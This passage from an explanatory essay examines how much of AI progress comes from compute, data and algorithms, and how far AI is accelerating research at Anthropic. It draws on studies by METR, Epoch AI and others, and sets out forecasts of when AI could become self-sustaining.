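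Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla finding, that developers should increase a model's training data in step with its size, gave a 3.7-fold gain, and all the other innovations they counted gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two largest innovations account for 88 percent of the total gain, and the transformer alone for 72 percent.

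Google published both ideas, so every other laboratory could read about these outside improvements for free. But they were worth most to laboratories that could buy a lot of chips, so a public method can still widen the lead of a project with more chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by 3,360 at the scale of 2023's leading models, but perhaps only by 20 for a model trained with about a millionth as much compute.

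Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. The study also stops at 2023, before laboratories relied heavily on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error.

If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on what new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers of the same design. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to a slightly simpler transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is. Some of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress may therefore come from buying more chips to train larger models of an existing design.

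### Better data

Laboratories also train their models on much better data than they used to. They have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, although changes to the algorithms themselves had begun to matter more by 2025.

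*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the idea by combining published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At the largest scale tested, the newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient as the oldest. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

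These models were small, and Patel and Han think that careful selection of text may matter less for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. Much of the work on model design served to keep very large training runs from breaking down or becoming too slow. The experiment also covers only the first stage of training, and many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage.

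Data is partly an outside input and partly a laboratory's own work. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same public archive of web pages, so the raw text came from outside and the improvement came from choosing which text to use. Laboratories also buy data. Epoch AI reports that the data supplier Surge AI had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data and practice environments for their models.

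### Improvements that laboratories don't publish

All these experiments use published methods, so they can't measure the effect of methods that laboratories keep secret. Using both public recipes and public text, Patel and Han found an efficiency gain of only 1.57-fold a year, far below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for the field. Secret methods may explain some of the difference, but the larger scale of leading models and the later stages of training may also contribute.

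The short lag of open-weight models roughly indicates how much secrecy helps the leading developers. If effective compute grows fortyfold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 3.4, which includes both the leaders' secret methods and their larger training runs. The advantage from secrecy could still be larger than that, because open-weight developers have secrets of their own and lag further behind the leaders' unreleased models.

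Anthropic evidently thinks its secrets are valuable. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### Shares that add up to more than 100 percent

If compute stopped growing, progress would fall by more than the 56 percent in the first calculation, because some efficiency gains work only in larger models. If two thirds of the efficiency gain is of this kind, roughly in line with Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a laboratory would lose that part as well, and its progress would fall by 85 percent. If compute kept growing but efficiency stopped improving, progress would fall by 44 percent. The two losses add up to 129 percent because the progress that needs both inputs is counted twice.

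Even these figures leave out some of the ways compute and algorithms depend on each other. Researchers need compute to discover better algorithms as well as to use them, and without better designs, some of the extra chips would have been useless. Nearly all of a laboratory's progress may therefore depend on outside suppliers, even if a large part of it also depends on the laboratory's own researchers.

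These influences are hard to separate statistically. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that a study of one field can miss ideas from neighbouring fields or the growing use of compute for experiments, and so credit the researchers it counted with improvements that came partly from elsewhere. It is also unclear which researchers to count. For chess programs, a study could include only the people who work on the best programs or everyone who researches game-playing software, and in a new field the narrower group often grows much faster.

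### Why writing most of the code isn't making most of the progress

Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents work more hours than its researchers. This may not mean that AI has passed crossover and become the main source of its own improvement. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will increasingly limit the pace. OpenAI's experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more compute by then.

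Automating most coding can speed up total AI progress by much less than it speeds up coding. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and AI instantly writes 80 percent of it. The same work now takes 68 percent as long, so research labour becomes 1.47 times as productive. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress becomes 1.21 times as fast, the square root of the productivity gain. Algorithms supply 44 percent of total progress in the first calculation, so total progress speeds up by only 9 percent.

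The actual effect at Anthropic appears to be larger. AI also helps with tasks other than writing code, and faster coding lets researchers try things they wouldn't have had time for. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs a similar calculation in reverse, from total progress back to labour productivity. If total progress doubled without faster growth in compute, algorithmic progress must have become perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that labour is now about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report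 about twelve times.

Most other people report much smaller gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff use stronger internal models, which could explain part of the difference, but people may also be poor judges of their own productivity.

If Cotra is right, AI supplies the equivalent of nine tenths of the research labour at Anthropic, but total progress has only doubled. Progress has grown less than labour because the supply of chips and new ideas hasn't kept up.

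### How well AI chooses experiments

AI could reduce a lab's dependence on chips by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn measured this ability on eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist hostile instructions. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

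This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. The models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but improvement in their best results has not sped up similarly.

People and models all used the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, so the test did not show whether a model can carry out its own ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn partly checked this by having Opus 4.8 both come up with the ideas and carry them out. It was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts, compared with 0.84 when the jobs were split, so splitting them made little difference for this model. Other models might differ, and a better coding agent might change the results for everyone.

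The tasks are also easier than much of the work at a leading laboratory. Each uses a single chip, and an automatic score quickly shows whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance.

They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Most followed or combined existing methods, some modified one, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models were thus building on published ideas, which remain an outside input even when an AI does all the work of combining them.

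### How close Anthropic is to crossover

A rough calculation from METR's estimates puts Anthropic short of crossover but not far from it. If Anthropic's earlier speed of improvement was 1, its current speed is 2, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then AI supplies 0.8 of that 2, or 40 percent, and everything else supplies the other 1.2.

METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier speed. AI's share would be 18 percent at 1.3 times and 53 percent at 3 times, so only the top of the range would put Anthropic past crossover. The calculation slightly understates AI's share because AI already helped a little in the earlier period. But it also credits AI with all the progress that would be lost without it, and some of that progress would also be lost without enough chips.

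AI currently contributes mostly by assisting people. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Even so, if AI accounts for 40 percent of the speed of progress, making its contribution 10 percent larger would raise the total speed by 4 percent.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that an earlier acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and laboratories can easily train models.

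Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the earlier acceleration to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its capability index nearly doubled. AI was doing little research at the time. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, so a new method can nearly double the pace of progress without much help from AI.

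Anthropic's judgement was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calls it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

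### What forecasters expect

Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration during that time. Better models should speed up research more, which would bring the next improvement sooner.

Yet by Cotra's own reasoning, AI's help must keep increasing just to maintain the new pace, because ideas get harder to find and the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving their productivity, progress would gradually slow towards its earlier rate.

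Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate of improvement in choosing experiments into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Kokotajlo and colleagues. The chance that this skill alone would produce an accelerating loop rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that the recent trend will continue, that it also holds for research on thousands of chips, and that AI will get better just as quickly at choosing which problems to work on.

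Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress was probably not yet self-sustaining. In a reanalysis that adds better choice of experiments, progress is self-sustaining for most plausible parameter values, but only in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress is self-sustaining only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30 percent of spending.

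Some people expect a slower takeoff because of shortages of training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such shortages would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

Other forecasters expect outside limits to matter more. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that when AI automates 95 percent of a process, the remaining 5 percent can still limit its speed. Laboratories must also pay for ever larger training runs, and over time most of that money must come from customers who put AI to use. The essay predicts that models will keep improving rapidly but that the wider economy probably won't take off within this decade.

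Earlier in 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's later findings make that view harder to defend for Anthropic, though not necessarily for the whole field.

Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait than Cotra does. His 2024 work with colleagues on measuring research progress gives a reason to be wary of extrapolating from one year at one company. They found that even with much longer records, there may be no measure of research effort that predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.
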